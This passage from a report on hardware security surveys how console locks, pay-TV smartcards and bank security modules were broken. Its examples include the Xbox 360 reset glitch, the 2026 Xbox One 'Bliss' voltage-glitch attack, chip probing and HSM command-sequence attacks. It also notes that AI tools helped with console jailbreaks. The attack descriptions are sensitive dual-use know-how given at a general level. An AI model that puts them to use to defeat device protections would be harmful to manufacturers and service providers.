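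A signature is secure only if its private key stays secret, and Sony exposed the PlayStation 3's key by mistake. Its signing method needed a new random number for each signature, but Sony used the same number every time. According to Prado, the group fail0verflow showed in December 2010 that anyone could calculate the private key from two signatures. This was at least as easy as any attack on the circuit board would have been.

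### Ways in without the key

Some Xbox hackers worried that publishing anything based on Microsoft's key would violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that Lexmark later used against Static Control. So they looked for attacks that didn't need the key, and found several.

One was in the code meant to stop the console after a failed check. The hidden code had to switch itself off, so that nobody could read it afterwards, and also halt the processor, but switching itself off would remove the instruction to halt. Microsoft's engineers therefore put the switch-off instruction at the last address in memory, a trick Steil calls brilliant. They expected the processor to stop with an error when it ran past the end, but it carried on from address zero, where attackers could place their own instructions.

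Another attack used a processor pin carried over from early PCs. Connecting it to ground with a single wire changed one bit of every address the processor requested. When the console started, the processor therefore read its first instructions from the flash memory instead of the hidden code, which bypassed the whole chain of checks.

The hidden code also followed a list of hardware settings from the flash memory without checking it. Microsoft tried to make this safe by blocking the dangerous commands, but attackers found other ways to express them. Choosing what to block always means guessing what attackers will try, and Harrison and colleagues found that the same kind of defence failed in other systems.

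Later, attackers didn't need to touch the board. Several approved games failed to check the length of the data in a saved game, so a specially made save file could take control of the game and, because games ran with full privileges, of the console too.

### The Xbox 360's processor

Microsoft fixed most of this in the Xbox 360 (2005). It paid for a custom processor with the boot code inside, so Huang could not have read the code with his method. The boot code checked a proper signature on the next stage. Tiny fuses in the processor stored a different key for each console and a record of updates that prevented the owner from reinstalling older software. A supervising program called a hypervisor kept games from running unsigned code.

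The first serious break exploited a mistake in the hypervisor, which checked only half of a 64-bit number and then used all of it, so an attacker could direct it to unprotected memory. At first the attack needed a copy of the game *King Kong* with an altered file that the game would load. Owners found it tedious to start the game every time, so hackers used the hardware to deliver the attack instead.

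They used two components that Microsoft hadn't considered important for security. The first was a small controller that managed power and other housekeeping, whose software the console never verified. It could prepare the harmful data and start copying it into memory, but couldn't choose the destination. The second was the graphics chip, which had a debugging port that stayed active for a moment during start-up. A modchip or a few added parts could set the destination through this port. The attack still depended on the flaw in the hypervisor, so it stopped working once Microsoft fixed that flaw in an update.

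Attackers then tried to reinstall the old, vulnerable software. The console compared a stored code with one it calculated using its own secret key, and refused to start if they differed. It compared them one byte at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, the same flaw that later exposed the laser cutter's code. Each correct byte therefore delayed the failure by about 2.2 milliseconds. A small circuit attached to the board could guess a byte, restart the console, time the failure and repeat until it had the full code, which took no more than a day. Each console had a different key, so every owner had to repeat the process.

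The reset glitch needed no such guessing. Prado dates it to 2011 and credits it to the hackers GliGli and Tiros. A modchip sent a pulse down the processor's reset line while the processor was comparing the fingerprint of the next piece of software with the correct one. The pulse was too short to restart the processor, but it made the comparison return zero, which meant "no difference". The processor then ran the altered software.

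The pulse had to arrive at exactly the right moment. Attackers first slowed the processor down, using a signal on the board, and timed the pulse by a set of status pins that showed how far the start-up had progressed. Microsoft spent several board revisions taking these aids away:

| Microsoft's change | Attackers' response |
|---|---|
| **Removed the signal that slowed the processor** | Slowed it with commands to the chip that set its clock |
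| **Added random delays and repeated checks to the software** | Put older software back |
| **Removed the wires from the status pins** | Reached the pins themselves, at the edge of the processor |
| **Moved the clock circuit into another chip** | Learned to control it there |

Most of these changes made a signal harder to reach, but an attacker who reached it could still use it. One company sold a plastic frame with spring-loaded contacts that fitted around the processor and touched the status pins.

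### The Xbox 360's disc drives

An owner who only wanted to play copied games could attack the disc drive instead of the processor. A copied game contains the same signed program as the original, so the processor will accept it. Only the drive can check whether the disc is genuine, and the processor has to rely on the drive's result. Microsoft gave each drive a secret key shared with its console and encrypted the messages about the disc's authenticity. But the drives were adapted standard products from several suppliers, and Microsoft didn't make sure that they protected the key or their software.

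The main revisions went roughly like this:

| Drive's protection | How attackers got past it |
|---|---|
| **None for the key or the software** | Read the key and installed altered software |
| **Encrypted and checked software** | Used a factory mode that accepted new software |
| **Memory sealed in the same package as the controller** | Found that the drive gave out its key if it was switched on with the tray half open |
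| **No way of asking for the key** | Lowered the voltage so that the memory seemed empty, which started the factory mode |
| **A wire in the package that blocked changes to the memory** | Drilled into the package and cut the wire |
| **Software and key both protected** | Got the key from a hacked processor and fitted a blank controller |

Companies sold kits that helped beginners drill in the right place to the right depth. One revision between the fourth and fifth had no protection at all, which suggests Microsoft had trouble getting its suppliers to remember what it had already learned.

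The last drives checked a signature on their software, and there was no obvious way to extract the key from them. The processor held a copy of the same key, so that copy had to be protected too. Microsoft protected both copies in the final version of the console. It switched off the status signals inside the processor, instead of just removing the wires, and apparently filtered the reset line there so that very short pulses had no effect.

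Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts widely consider this version secure against physical attack. That is good evidence that Microsoft had closed the known routes, but weaker evidence that no others exist, because this version came late in the console's life and anyone who wanted a hacked Xbox 360 could buy an older one. Microsoft couldn't add the new circuits to consoles it had already sold, so those stayed vulnerable.

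### Six ways for a circuit board to fail

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, including those on the Xbox consoles, and sorted them by what the designers had failed to do:

| Class | The design failed to... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Check that stored software or data is genuine | A voting machine on which researchers installed a chess program |
| **2** | Encrypt secrets outside a chip | The original Xbox's key |
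| **3** | Verify the identity of a connected component | A replacement phone screen that sends false touches |
| **4** | Check data for changes as it enters a chip | A fingerprint reader that accepts a replayed fingerprint |
| **5** | Restrict components that it can't trust | The debugging port on the Xbox 360's graphics chip |
| **6** | Nothing, because cryptographic design can't help | Parts added to a fan's control circuit that turn the fan off |

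Nearly all the console attacks belong to the first two classes. Harrison and colleagues argue that most attacks on boards result from missing or faulty security design, and that signatures, encryption and careful programming would have prevented them. Other researchers cite modchips as a reason to develop new tamper sensors. Harrison and colleagues reply that the attacks show that boards need protection, but not that existing methods are inadequate.

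The review supports the first half of this very well. There is much less evidence for the second half, because most of the fifty attacks were on systems with hardly any protection to test. Apart from some small processors that researchers attacked with voltage glitches, the two Xbox consoles were the only systems in the review whose designers had tried to protect the board this way and failed.

The Xbox 360 also shows how hard the advice is to follow. Microsoft had money, good engineers and a strong financial motive, yet it needed two generations of consoles to remove the mistakes that attackers had found, even though each one looks basic in hindsight. Anyone planning a similar lock will probably make mistakes too.

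The classification of glitches is also debatable. Harrison and colleagues put the reset glitch in class 1 because the processor ran software it should have rejected. But the attackers did this by interfering with the electrical conditions under which the processor did its check, without forging a signature or breaking a cipher. Repeated checks, random delays and non-cryptographic changes to the silicon made this harder. The argument works if "security design" includes how a chip responds to a bad reset or power supply. A designer who considered only signatures and encryption would have left the Xbox 360 open to the glitch.

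### What it costs to attack the chip instead

If a board is well designed, attackers can still target the chip itself, but they may have to understand more than a billion transistors rather than the tens to thousands of components on a board.

Huang's parts cost $83. Reconstructing a chip can cost far more than most people would spend to avoid paying for games. Anderson reports that laboratories in China charge about 30 cents per gate (a basic logic circuit), which comes to $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates.

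A business that could spread the cost of extracting a key over many copies might find it worthwhile, unless each chip had its own key. Every original Xbox used the same key, which was exposed on the circuit board.

Harrison and colleagues accept that a state may be willing to attack the chip itself. They still recommend securing the board first, because otherwise even a state would attack the board, which is cheaper.

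### Power, reset and plain wires

Some signals on a board, such as the plain voltage that switches on the cutter's laser, can't carry a cryptographic signature. A chip can't detect whether a low voltage on its reset pin came from the security part or from a wire the owner soldered on.

This matters most for a lock attached from outside, because the simplest way for a separate module to stop a device is to cut its power or hold it in reset. Nintendo's chip worked this way, and people could defeat it by cutting one pin, without knowing what signals the two chips exchanged.

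Alternatively, the module can send a signed message that the device checks before it will run. The owner can't imitate the message with a battery, but the device now needs a protected key, software that the owner can't change, and a check that withstands glitches. Much of the lock is then inside the device, and a manufacturer can't add that part to a finished chip by attaching a module to the board.

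The security module also depends on signals from outside. Its owner controls its power and can restart it, give it too little power or interrupt it at a chosen moment. Researchers have bypassed the protections of TPMs, the security chips in many PCs, by resetting them separately from the main processor. If a module kept its count of the days left on a licence in memory that is erased when the power goes off, unplugging it might be enough to restart the count.

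For signals like these, Harrison and colleagues recommend detecting tampering, for example with an enclosure that detects cutting or sensors that measure a board's electrical properties. Inspecting the board before delivery won't help if the attack happens later on the owner's desk, so the sensors must keep working there. It is hard to say how well they would work, because Harrison and colleagues found few measurements of how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and most designers had tested their sensors on examples they chose themselves.

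A chip can filter its reset line, as the last Xbox 360 model apparently did, but it still needs power. According to Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, a hacker finally broke the Xbox One in 2026 by briefly collapsing the processor's supply voltage, because reset glitches didn't work.

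## Why did the Xbox One hold from 2013 to 2026, and what broke it?

Microsoft began securing the Xbox One while hackers were still attacking the Xbox 360. Tony Chen started working on Xbox security in 2011, the year of the reset glitch, and developed the new console with the chip maker AMD, according to his Microsoft staff profile (*Tony Chen*). He explained the design at two conferences in 2019. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, the abstract of his talk, Chen (2019) wrote that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that no one had done this to the Xbox One in nearly six years on sale.

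The console held for more than six years after that. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack he called Bliss, which gave him complete control of the original 2013 model.

### A lock worth ten games

Chen's team wanted getting around the lock to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's account of the talk. At $60 a game, an owner who paid $700 for a modification would have to pirate twelve games to save money.

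An attack costs F/N + v per console, where F is the cost of discovering it, N is the number of people who use it, and v is the cost of applying it to one more console. So many people would like free games that F/N is very small, so Microsoft had to keep v above $600 to meet its goal.

Altering the circuits inside a modern chip costs far more than the price of ten games, so Microsoft's team trusted the inside of the console's main chip and nothing else. It assumed that the owner could read or replace anything in the flash memory, the hard drive, the disc drive and even the main memory. Harrison and colleagues quote Chen as saying that "every exposed pin" on the circuit board was a place to attack.

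### What was inside the chip

A small security processor sits in a corner of the main chip. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed summary of Gaasedelen's talk, explains that this processor decrypts the first pieces of software before it lets the main processor run. The keys stay inside the chip, unlike the key of the first Xbox, and each is available only during the stage of start-up that needs it. Only the first code that runs can access the most valuable key.

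The main processor decrypts a game inside the chip and encrypts it again with a different key before writing it to main memory. Someone who tapped the memory's wires, as Huang once considered doing, would record only encrypted data.

Microsoft also divided the software into compartments. A hypervisor runs separate operating systems for apps and for games, so an attacker who takes over an app still has to break out of its compartment. The system software is stored read-only, and updates replace it as a whole. Restarting the console returns it to a known state, so the attacker has to break in again.

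The start-up sequence looks roughly like this:

```
start-up code  -->  boot loaders  -->  hypervisor  -->  operating systems  -->  games
(fixed in chip)     (updates can replace everything from here on)
```

Everything that updates could replace was also disposable. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, the keys changed along with the software, so breaking one version did not help an attacker decrypt or run the next. In a simplified form:

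```
key for version 5 = f(secret in the chip, version 5)
key for version 6 = f(secret in the chip, version 6)
```

An attacker who steals the first key can read version 5, but can't calculate the second key without the secret. This made the Xbox One's security much easier to renew than that of the printers and cars described earlier, except for the start-up code, which is a permanent part of the silicon.

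### Smaller breaks

Attackers got into parts of the console before 2026. A flaw that ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* dates to 2017 let owners reach restricted storage and alter their saved games, but Microsoft fixed it before the details came out.

In 2024, attacks went further when a program called Collateral Damage used an ordinary app from Microsoft's store to take control of the operating system that runs apps. In *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, De Meo relayed one developer's explanation that this was not a jailbreak, because Microsoft already let owners into the same compartment through an official developer mode. The other developer later said he wouldn't call it a proper hack either, since it never reached the host system that controls the compartments.

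Around the same time, a group of hobbyists found a way to copy games in decrypted form. As Xbox One Research (2024) explained, they used a flaw in the game Warhammer: Vermintide 2 to get inside the games compartment, then had the console attach another game's files there. When a new version of the system software stopped this, they found they could detach Vermintide 2 while it was still running and attach the other game in its place. Microsoft closed the flaw behind Collateral Damage and withdrew the app.

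The Xbox One's security had therefore partly failed by 2024, when some of its games leaked. But owners still couldn't play pirated games on the console, and Microsoft could repair this kind of damage with an update.

### Two drops in voltage

Gaasedelen started in early 2024 and targeted the start-up code, which was only about 19 kilobytes. The user mike_hearn said in crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* that Microsoft had written the code itself and never published it, so somebody had to read it out of the chip with an electron microscope. Having the code barely helped, because it contained no known bugs.

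That left fault injection, but Microsoft had removed the aids attackers had relied on with the Xbox 360. The Xbox One had no usable reset pin and no way to slow the clock, and fuses in the chip permanently switched off the status codes that would have shown how far the start-up had progressed. The start-up code also paused 37 times for random periods. By The CyberSec Guru's figures, these pauses made up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions the processor executed, so the program reached a given point at a different time on each start-up.

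Gaasedelen had never glitched a chip before. He measured tiny changes in the chip's power use to work out roughly what it was doing. Then, hundreds of times, he collapsed its supply voltage for a fraction of a millionth of a second. One of these drops made the processor skip the check that kept the status codes off, which let him follow the program from then on.

Gaasedelen next targeted the moment when the start-up code copies the beginning of the next program from flash memory. An owner can write anything to that memory. A voltage drop during the copying left some of his data where the processor reads the address of its next instruction, so it jumped to an address he had chosen.

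On most consoles, this would have been enough to break the security. But Chen's team had expected someone to glitch the start-up code eventually, so they had divided even this small program into compartments. A memory protection unit, a circuit that restricts which parts of memory a piece of code can use, confined Gaasedelen to the section that reads flash memory. According to the ConsoleMods timeline, he ran code in the start-up program on 12 May, apparently in 2024. He presented a complete attack almost two years later.

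Bliss solves this by using two glitches in the same start. The first interrupts the processor while it is setting up the memory protection, which then never comes on. The second is the copying glitch, and the attacker's code now has access to everything. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at around 1% for each:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 attempts

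A small circuit can restart the console all day, so these odds are less of an obstacle than they would be for a person. At five attempts a second, 10,000 attempts take about 33 minutes. Finding the right timing took far longer. Skipping the memory protection changed when the second glitch had to arrive, so Gaasedelen had to search for the timing again. That search took millions of automatic restarts and wore out several of the console's memory chips.

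### Why the later layers didn't help

Each layer of the Xbox One's software runs only if the layer before it has checked its signature. The start-up code runs first, so the console has to trust it without a check. An attacker who controls that code can skip the check on the boot loader and run an altered one, which can accept an altered hypervisor, and so on up to the games. The altered hypervisor still isolates its compartments, but under rules the attacker chooses.

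The changing keys didn't prevent the attack either, because Bliss takes over before the security processor has calculated the keys for the later stages and locked away what it used to calculate them. In the simplified scheme above, the attacker doesn't have to learn the chip's secret, because he can make the chip's cryptographic hardware use it. Gaasedelen decrypted each stage of the boot software this way.

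Microsoft can't fix this in consoles it has already sold. An update replaces software in flash memory, and the attacker takes control before the console runs any of it. The start-up code is built into the chip, so fixing it would require a new chip.

Microsoft has one option left, because online play depends on its servers. A hacked console can misreport its software, but mike_hearn pointed out that the servers can still recognize it as a 2013 model, so Microsoft can treat it with suspicion.

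### Who can use it

Gaasedelen's attack applies only to the original 2013 model, as KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked* also reported. By the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect sudden voltage drops, and later models, from the Xbox One S to the current Series X, have a second processor that protects the start-up process. Gaasedelen thinks a glitch might also defeat the logic that reads those circuits. He hasn't tried it and has no plans to, so we know little about how secure the later models are.

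The attack on a 2013 console is now cheap. The parts cost much less than one game, far below the $600, or ten games, that Microsoft wanted an attack to cost, and nobody has to repeat the two years of research. The owner has to open the case, remove a few small components, solder on three or four wires and attach a hobbyist microcontroller with a transistor. In Gaasedelen's setup the attack succeeds within 1 to 30 minutes, and others may reduce this to seconds.

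Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the latest consoles had no known vulnerabilities to modchips. Because of Bliss, that is no longer true of the original Xbox One. Bliss is a board-level attack by their definition, which includes glitching, because the attacker changes only the electrical conditions outside an intact chip. Microsoft had followed much of their advice against glitching, which is to add random delays and to watch for any output that attackers could use to time a glitch. It had removed the outputs it knew about, but Gaasedelen found another in the faint electrical pulses that the chip gave off as it read its fuses.

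### Ten years of waiting, two years of work

How long a lock survives depends on how long it takes for someone capable to decide to attack it, and how long the attack then takes. The first depends mostly on people's motives, and only the second measures the lock's strength. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013. Gaasedelen started work on it in early 2024 and presented the result in March 2026, so he worked on it for about two of the twelve years and four months between its release and his presentation.

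*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked*, a blog post, says the console lasted so long mostly because few people cared enough to hack it. Nearly all of its games were also on PC, where people could pirate them more easily, and hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs could pay $19 for the developer mode.

That probably goes too far, because hobbyists kept trying and published partial attacks for years. A reputation for being unhackable also attracts researchers who don't want free games. Gaasedelen, for example, no longer plays video games and said he wanted to help people repair and preserve old consoles. If the lock had been easy to break, someone like him would presumably have done it for fun in 2014.

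We also don't know how many people tried seriously and gave up, because people who give up rarely publish. Nor can we assume that the work would have taken two years in 2013. Gaasedelen had Chen's 2019 talk to study, and he used AI extensively to write software that imitated the start-up code, so that he could try out attacks without wearing out more hardware. An attacker in 2013 would have had neither the talk nor the AI tools.

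Still, the two years that one newcomer to glitching spent on the attack are a better starting point than the full twelve for estimating how long this design would resist a determined opponent. A well-funded team that started at launch and worked on several consoles in parallel might well have been faster. The twelve years mattered more to Microsoft, which had stopped making the console in 2020, because the lock had protected sales for the product's whole commercial life.

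### The PlayStation 4 and the Switch

Two rival consoles gave attackers better reasons to try, because many of their most popular games were not available on PC.

| | On sale | Major public break | Where the flaw was | Could an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PlayStation 4** | November 2013 | By early 2018 | Web browser and operating system | Yes |
| **Switch** | March 2017 | April 2018 | Start-up code | No |
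| **Xbox One** | November 2013 | March 2026 | Chip's response to voltage drops | No |

The PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month as the Xbox One. By early 2018, hackers were combining flaws in its browser and operating system to run copied games on consoles still running older system software. Chen's 2019 abstract listed it as another console that nobody had cracked, which overstated its security. Sony could fix each flaw in an update, so owners who wanted to exploit one had to stop updating and give up online play until someone found another flaw.

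The lock on Nintendo's Switch lasted 13 months. The console used a standard Nvidia chip whose start-up code had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB. That code didn't properly check how much data to copy, so a request that was too long overwrote part of its memory and let the attacker take over. Researchers called this attack Fusée Gelée. Nintendo could fix the flaw only by changing the chips in new consoles. In *The Power of Physical Access*, Trent (2019) described how far the Switch's modding community had got within two years of the console's launch, and argued that attackers with physical access and almost no money would always win eventually.

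The comparison supports both explanations. The consoles with more exclusive games fell sooner, as one would expect if motive mattered. But motive explains only why people examined the Switch's start-up code. They succeeded because it contained a mistake. Microsoft had kept the Xbox One's start-up code free of such mistakes, so people who read it found nothing comparable, and an attacker had to spend two years on voltage attacks instead.

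Three consoles are too few to separate the two effects properly. Microsoft's design also helped weaken attackers' motive, since an attack that works only until the next update is less attractive.

Newer consoles haven't held as long as the Xbox One did. In September 2026 hackers released a PlayStation 5 jailbreak that worked on almost every version of the console's system software and could run the latest games (TechSpot, 2026, *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version*). Hackers jailbroke the Switch 2 in October 2026, 16 months after its launch, with help from OpenAI's programming tool Codex, though the jailbreak still took some effort to use (Mirchandani, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*). According to a participant in the Hacker News thread, the Switch 2's chip runs sensitive code on two processors at once and compares them to catch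 glitches, so Nintendo had apparently learned from the first Switch.

If AI tools can do much of the tedious work of finding an attack, F falls, and a lock gains fewer years of protection from being uninteresting to attackers. A hobbyist who would never have spent two years attacking an unpopular console might do it if the work took two weekends.

### Letting the hobbyists in

Pirates and Linux enthusiasts both had reason to break the first Xbox's single lock, as Steil pointed out. The Xbox One's developer mode let hobbyists install their own programs without breaking the console's locks, including emulators that run games for older consoles. These programs ran only in the apps compartment, where they couldn't run copied Xbox games. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* noted that parts of the community considered hacking the console unnecessary because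 of developer mode.

Legitimate access of this kind removes attackers and also people who would have helped pirates unintentionally. Many people who like to study locked devices have no interest in piracy, but pirates can use whatever they publish.

Developer mode also carries some risk, because it lets everyone run their own code on a locked console. ConsoleMods lists several flaws that gave developer mode users more control over the apps compartment than Microsoft had intended. Microsoft could take this risk only because it had built the compartments first. On the original Xbox, where every game ran with full privileges, developer mode would have given users control of the whole console.

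The arrangement works only as long as hobbyists are content with what they get. The blog post that blamed indifference also reports that Microsoft later restricted what people could run in developer mode, apparently after pressure from Nintendo over emulators, and that some of the motive for hacking then returned. By October 2026 Microsoft was becoming more permissive again. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes a new division, Xbox Labs, through which the company hopes to benefit from AI-assisted modding instead of fighting it.

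Paying people who report flaws can also turn attackers into helpers, but it can backfire. *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) describes a hacker called Jordy who found two flaws in the PlayStation 5 and reported them to HackerOne, a company that handles such payments. Somebody else had already reported both, so he would not be paid. He announced that an attack using them would soon be public.

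## How did security chips fare against attackers with laboratories?

Most people who attacked consoles had a soldering iron and some cheap electronics, but pirates who sold counterfeit pay-TV cards earned enough to hire laboratories that could open a chip and trace its circuits. By mid-1995, these pirates were costing Sky, Britain's main satellite broadcaster, 5% of its revenue, according to *Copyright and DRM*.

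### One key for every viewer

A satellite signal can cover all of Europe, but a broadcaster has usually bought the rights to a film for only one or two countries. Broadcasters therefore scrambled the picture and gave each subscriber a smartcard, a plastic card containing a tiny computer, to put in the set-top box. About twice a second, the card calculated a new key and passed it to the box, which used it to unscramble the picture:

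```
picture key = f(master key in the card, latest broadcast messages)
```

This is key supply, but everyone receives the same broadcast signal. Every box therefore needs the same picture key at the same moment, and every card needs the same master key to calculate it. Extracting the master key from one card was thus a class break.

Some attackers wanted to watch television. People across Europe had been picking up *Star Trek* from British satellites until it was scrambled in 1993, and nobody in Germany could buy it legally. *Tamper Resistance* says this led many engineering students to work on breaking pay-TV cards. Pirates could also sell forged cards openly in Ireland until the law changed, and in Canada until 2002.

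The first attacks did not tamper with the chip itself. A broadcaster could send only about ten control messages a second, so sending permission to each of five million subscribers would have taken nearly six days. Broadcasters therefore mostly sent cancellations, which viewers blocked with the interposers described earlier. Petrie's off-switch for AI chips avoids this problem because the chip stops working if it receives no messages.

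Other viewers copied the picture keys from a paid-up card and posted them online for people who had recorded the scrambled programme. This was a minor nuisance because few people wanted to connect a computer to their set-top box. A more serious leak came when someone bought a second-hand PC, recovered its deleted files out of curiosity, and found a broadcaster's entire subscriber system, including the master keys.

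### Needles on the chip

Once broadcasters had blocked the easy attacks, pirates opened the cards. Nitric acid dissolves the epoxy around a chip. A probing station, which is a microscope with very fine movable needles, can then touch individual wires on the silicon. Chip makers use these stations for testing, and anyone can buy one second-hand. The pirates put a needle on the bus, the set of wires between the processor and its memory, and recorded the program and keys as they travelled along it.

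The broadcasters' first defence was to give each card several keys or algorithms and use only some at a time, so that the rest never appeared on the bus. When pirate cards came on the market, the broadcasters sent a command that switched genuine cards to an unused key. The pirate cards stopped working until someone repeated the attack.

Oliver Kömmerling, a specialist in opening chips, got around this by damaging the part of the processor that interprets instructions, so that the processor could no longer jump from one part of the program to another. It then read its memory in order, and a needle on the bus picked up everything, including the keys held in reserve.

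Broadcasters could issue new cards, but each cost several dollars and most subscriptions were under $20 a month, so they didn't want to replace the cards more than once a year. Pirates could copy a new card within months. Between replacements, broadcasters sent the cards small programs to run and used the results in calculating the key. If a pirate card behaved even slightly differently from a genuine one, it produced the wrong key and the picture stayed scrambled.

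One system, Eurocrypt, could also shut out a single card whose secrets had leaked. It divided the cards into two groups, divided each group into two again, and so on, with a key for every group. To exclude one card, the broadcaster sent a new master key to the half without that card, then to the half of the remaining cards without that card, until only the excluded card was left. Ten million cards required about 24 halvings. Some group keys also had to change because the excluded card held them, but the operation took fewer than 50 messages in total.

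These measures made pay-TV much easier to repair than car immobilizers, and they worked because the box had to keep receiving new messages to show anything. Still, they mostly just delayed the pirates, because a broadcaster that sends an update has to know what is wrong with the pirate cards, and the pirates can study the update too.

### Tapping the wire between two chips

The next cards had a second chip inside the plastic to do the cryptography. A pirate would now have to reconstruct the chip's circuits instead of copying software. But the designers had divided the work badly:

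```
crypto chip  --picture key-->  processor  --if allowed-->  set-top box
```

The crypto chip computed the picture key whether or not the customer had paid, and the processor then passed the key on only if they had. Pirates tapped the wire between the two chips and took the key before the processor could withhold it.

Even perfect cryptography would have made no difference in this design. If the crypto chip had checked the subscription itself and calculated nothing for people who hadn't paid, they would have had no key to steal from the wire. A paying customer could still have tapped the wire and shared the keys.

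Designers then moved the cryptography into the processor. A patient attacker could trace a circuit of a few thousand gates by hand from photographs. Larger circuits required equipment to remove the chip's layers one at a time, an electron microscope to photograph each layer, and software to reconstruct the circuit from the images. By the late 1990s some pirates were paying commercial laboratories to do this. These laboratories mainly looked for patent infringements in chips, and makers of rival printer cartridges also hired them.

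The British pirate Chris Cary paid a company in Canada $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card. Spread over a hypothetical 10,000 forged cards, that would have added $10.50 to the cost of each, less than the price of a month's subscription.

Sky sent a spy to work in Cary's Dublin sales office, where she copied documents showing that he really ran the business from Britain. The authorities didn't want to prosecute, so Sky brought a private prosecution and won. Cary absconded from an open prison, and Sky's detectives tracked him down in New Zealand.

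Putting secret algorithms into the processor's circuits left only a handful of laboratories able to attack the cards. The industry gave many of them consultancy work and watched the others. Anderson attributes much of the fall in piracy to legal action, and to companies learning to combine it with technical measures, so the chips in the later cards would have done worse alone than their record suggests.

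### What a laboratory costs

In 1995 the chip maker STM began covering its smartcard chips with a shield made of a fine metal sensor wire that zigzagged across the surface. If the wire was broken when the chip powered up, the chip overwrote its keys. Attackers learned to get through the shield with a focused ion beam, which rented for about $100 an hour in 2020. The beam can drill a hole between adjacent runs of the wire, line it with insulator and fill it with metal to make a new contact.

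Anderson reported in 2020 that laboratories charged 30 cents per gate to reverse-engineer a chip. At that price, a typical smartcard cost $30,000 and a chip with 100 million gates would cost $30 million, although an attacker would probably need only the part that contains the lock. Reverse-engineering is a one-off cost, F in the earlier formula. Copying another card of the same type then requires only that card's memory contents.

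The contents of a chip's memory have become easier to get. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods showed that a modern electron microscope could read the whole memory of a typical security chip, with about half a dozen wrong bits. If each chip holds different keys, an attacker must still repeat this step for every chip, but doing so is no longer impractical.

Attackers can also break chips already in use with methods that nobody knew about when the chips were designed. In 2001, Anderson helped the chip maker Actel design protections for a chip, including defences against every attack the team knew of. Years later, Skorobogatov used a detector sold to amateur astronomers to read the chip's keys from the faint infrared light that transistors give off as they switch.

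Anderson's assessment changed with each edition of his textbook. In 2001 he knew of no technology that would protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. By the second edition, he thought an attack could take a year and cost over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In the 2020 edition he thought attackers were catching up again, and expected the cost of cloning a smartcard to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps a few thousand.

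AI tools may make these attacks even easier. Attackers can rent the equipment and buy the software for reconstructing circuits, so skilled reverse engineers are the scarce resource, according to Anderson. Once a laboratory has read a chip's memory, much of the remaining work is understanding an unfamiliar program. The best AI model that Spence and colleagues tested did this well even when the program was heavily protected. Their tests didn't include preparing a chip or tracing its circuits, so we can infer little from them about how much AI would reduce the physical work.

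### A box that erases its keys

Smartcards have to be cheap and thin, but banks can spend thousands of dollars on a hardware security module, a shielded computer that checks customers' PINs without letting the bank's own staff see them. The best known is the IBM 4758, which IBM designed to stop attacks by funded organizations. It was the first commercial product to meet the highest of the four levels in the US government's standard for such devices.

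Its designers could learn from many earlier failures. The first modules had lid switches that cut power to the key memory, so attackers cut through the casing somewhere else. Manufacturers then set the electronics in hard epoxy, which a patient person could scrape away with a knife. IBM tried winding a thin wire through the epoxy so that breaking it would erase the keys, but an attacker could slowly sandblast the surface away and bypass each piece of wire as it appeared.

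The 4758 replaced the wire with a membrane wrapped around the whole device. The membrane was a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag tracks running through it that carried a current. The tracks were made of nearly the same material as the sheet and the filling around it, so someone cutting in would have trouble finding them, let alone bypassing them. If any track broke, the module erased its keys.

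A solid aluminium shield inside the membrane blocked radio emissions, and a filter kept attackers from learning what the processor was doing from its power supply. If the shield had been outside the membrane, an attacker could have cut a slot in it to act as an antenna.

Erasing a key is also harder than it sounds. Memory that has held the same key for years can keep an imprint of it. In one module, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values when the power came back on, which was enough to recover the keys. The type of memory used in these modules can also keep its contents without power for several seconds below about −20°C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze a module, cut off its power, and get the memory out before the keys faded, so the better modules treat extreme cold as an attack.

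Anderson and his students tried hard to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005, but never found a way through its hardware. No console or smartcard held up as well against him or anyone else with comparable skills. We can't tell from this how a national laboratory would have done, since one that succeeded would probably not have published.

### Asking the box for its keys

They got the secrets out anyway, by sending the module commands. A simplified, invented module shows how this can happen. It holds two keys, A and B, and never reveals either. It accepts two commands, both of which seem reasonable:

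```
export(B, A)    gives key B, encrypted with key A, for moving it to another module
decrypt(x, A)   decrypts the message x with key A
```

A programmer runs the first command and submits its encrypted result to the second as if it were an ordinary message. The module decrypts it and returns key B. Both commands work as designed, and the programmer never has to touch the membrane.

Mike Bond and Anderson found flaws of this general kind in the banking software that most 4758 customers ran. Someone with access to the computer connected to the module could send it a series of commands that made it leak PINs or keys. IBM had mathematically verified the module's operating system, but that didn't help because the flaws were in the set of commands. Many of the flaws came from older devices that the module had to stay compatible with. Most competing modules were worse. The card company Visa also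 kept requiring new operations, some of which created new flaws in every bank's modules at once.

Buyers could easily have missed this risk, because the government certificate covered only the hardware and they might reasonably have thought it meant the whole product was secure. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a flaw in another company's module by testing the emulator that came with its development kit. The flaw let them install their own software in a real module and extract all its secrets.

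Designers can give a module fewer commands than a bank needs, which should leave fewer combinations to get wrong. But somebody has to be able to load and replace keys and update the software, and an attacker can try to misuse each of these functions.

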